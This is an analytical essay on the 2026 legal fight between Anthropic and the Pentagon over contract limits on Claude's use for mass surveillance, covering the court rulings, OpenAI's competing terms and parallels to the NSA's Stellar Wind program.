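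The Pentagon argued that the dispute was about who controls military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei replied that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier who might object in the middle of a war, but the Pentagon could do that by buying from somebody else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

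OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. The terms it first published allowed "all lawful purposes" and required the handling of private information to comply with listed existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection outside FISA. After criticism, OpenAI announced new wording in early March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. It also said the NSA and other defense intelligence agencies could not use its services without a further change to the contract. Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

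In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had lost only one of many suppliers.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27 on nearly all its claims. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing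 Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. Michael's emails damaged the government's case. He wrote to Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, that he thought they were "very close" on the contract language.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Its case concerned a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition requires no bad motive. The question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," according to a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in the case.

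Anthropic answered that it had no way to switch Claude off once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority rejected this argument because the company trains each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

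Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, since "manipulate" appears in it beside words like "sabotage." ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Her reading seems the more natural one, because if openly refusing to allow a use counts as manipulation, nearly any restrictive software license could make its seller a security risk.

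On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings concern how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that refuses to help, so neither settles whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

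### Who decides what "lawful" means

Critics of the "any lawful use" clause doubt that the word "lawful" limits an intelligence agency much, and Stellar Wind is their best evidence. John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel wrote secret opinions declaring the program lawful despite FISA. He argued that Congress had not clearly meant FISA to restrict the President's power to order searches for national security, and could not have restricted that power anyway. An AI company with an "any lawful use" contract in 2001 would have had no grounds to object, and would probably never have seen the opinions.

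Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, drew on the NSA's record to argue that OpenAI's first contract terms permitted domestic surveillance because they deferred to Executive Order 12333. The NSA has used that order to collect communications from cables abroad, which also carry Americans' messages. According to Justia Verdict's summary, Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argued that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want an explicit ban in its contract.

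The inference is sound but limited, and it also weakens the case for Anthropic's preferred wording. "Mass surveillance of Americans" has no settled legal definition, and government lawyers could interpret it as narrowly as Yoo interpreted FISA. OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance has the same weakness, since the NSA describes its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental. An explicit ban is harder to interpret narrowly, but government lawyers could still interpret it in secret.

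The Pentagon replied that existing law is enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Internal rules also limit what defense intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans. The Pentagon's answer is weakest on purchased data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points out that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, so a use could be very unpopular and still legal. The executive branch can also rewrite its internal rules without a vote in Congress.

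A better reply is that voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, and a company that can block surveillance now might later block something the public wants. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, said a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. This argument is a strong reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker one for leaving them to the Pentagon. Most members of Congress did not know about Stellar Wind, so elected government as a whole did not decide on it.

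Defenders of AI can also argue that it would make surveillance easier to audit. Even software without a language model could have detected the NSA's alert list of unapproved telephone numbers within a day by comparing every search with the list of approved numbers. A language model could also read analysts' written justifications and pick out doubtful ones. But an automated auditor that used the NSA's own interpretation of the court order would have approved the alert list too. AI auditing would therefore be most valuable if a court or another outside body wrote the auditor's instructions and received its findings directly.

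### How far the analogy holds

The legal problem has changed most. To approve Stellar Wind, Yoo had to argue that the President could override FISA. An agency that buys location histories and has a model analyze them may not be breaking any statute, so it would not need a secret legal opinion as extreme as Yoo's. Officials evaded a law in Stellar Wind, but the main difficulty with purchased data is that Congress has not written a law to restrict its use. The bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 is a closer precedent, because the government relied on a very broad reading of a law instead of defying one.

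The companies also behaved differently, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. AT&T cooperated in secret, whereas Anthropic argued publicly with the Pentagon. But *USA Today* reported in 2006 that another telephone company, Qwest, had declined to supply call records without a court order, and that the NSA had suggested this could hurt its chances of future classified work. A lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive confirmed the refusal. The NSA still had the other carriers, just as the Pentagon still has eight AI suppliers. The public heard about the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because a company rejected them, and may hear much less about how the companies that accepted them are helping.

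Penalties for refusing are also harsher and more public now. Qwest reportedly risked losing contracts, while Anthropic lost its government business and received a label that Congress had intended for saboteurs. Congress gave immunity to the telephone companies that helped with Stellar Wind. An executive comparing these outcomes would have good reason to cooperate.

Analysis of stored data is harder for outsiders to discover than a wiretap. Room 641A required cabinets, cables and technicians, and one of the technicians kept the documents. A model running on a classified network over data the government already holds leaves no such traces outside the agency. Plaintiffs would probably find it harder to establish standing, since they would have to show that a computer had searched their records without physical evidence like the splitter. FISA also offers little protection once the government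 has the data, because its rules mostly govern how agencies acquire communications. Section 702 is a partial exception because its rules also limit searches of the collected messages, but the FBI's improper searches show how hard those limits are to enforce.

### Landau's questions applied to AI

Susan Landau asks who controls a wiretapping system, how it limits what it collects and how it logs its use. These questions apply fairly well to AI, though she did not propose extending them to governments' use of language models. On a related subject, she and 13 other security researchers wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which opposed software that scans the files on people's own phones for illegal material, in some designs using machine learning. They warned that governments could expand what such software searches for.

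The Pentagon had almost complete control of Claude. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model once it was in place or shut it down. Its ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. AT&T's ordinary technicians, who were kept out of Room 641A, were in much the same position.

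The AI equivalent of Landau's "two-person control" would require someone outside the agency to approve major changes in what a system searches for. Michael complained about a similar arrangement, having to call Anthropic for an exception. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that sought this role could risk a designation of its own. A court official or an inspector from another branch would be a better approver, since neither is a private company with a veto.

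The most important limits on surveillance with AI are on which data a model can search. A wiretap can be placed on a cable where it picks up less domestic traffic, but a model can search whatever its operators connect to it. An agency could, for example, keep purchased location data apart from intercepted messages and require a court order before a model searches both for an American's name. The system itself would have to enforce that separation. The contract terms that the Pentagon and its suppliers fought over did not enforce it.

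The Pentagon's version of Claude already logs a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block a prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Useful logs would also record which data the model searched and whom it flagged, and someone outside the agency would have to read them. Landau's original argument anticipated the danger of keeping such records. A log of an agency's questions, stored beside profiles of millions of citizens, would be more useful to a foreign spy than the wiretap requests that Salt Typhoon's hackers copied.
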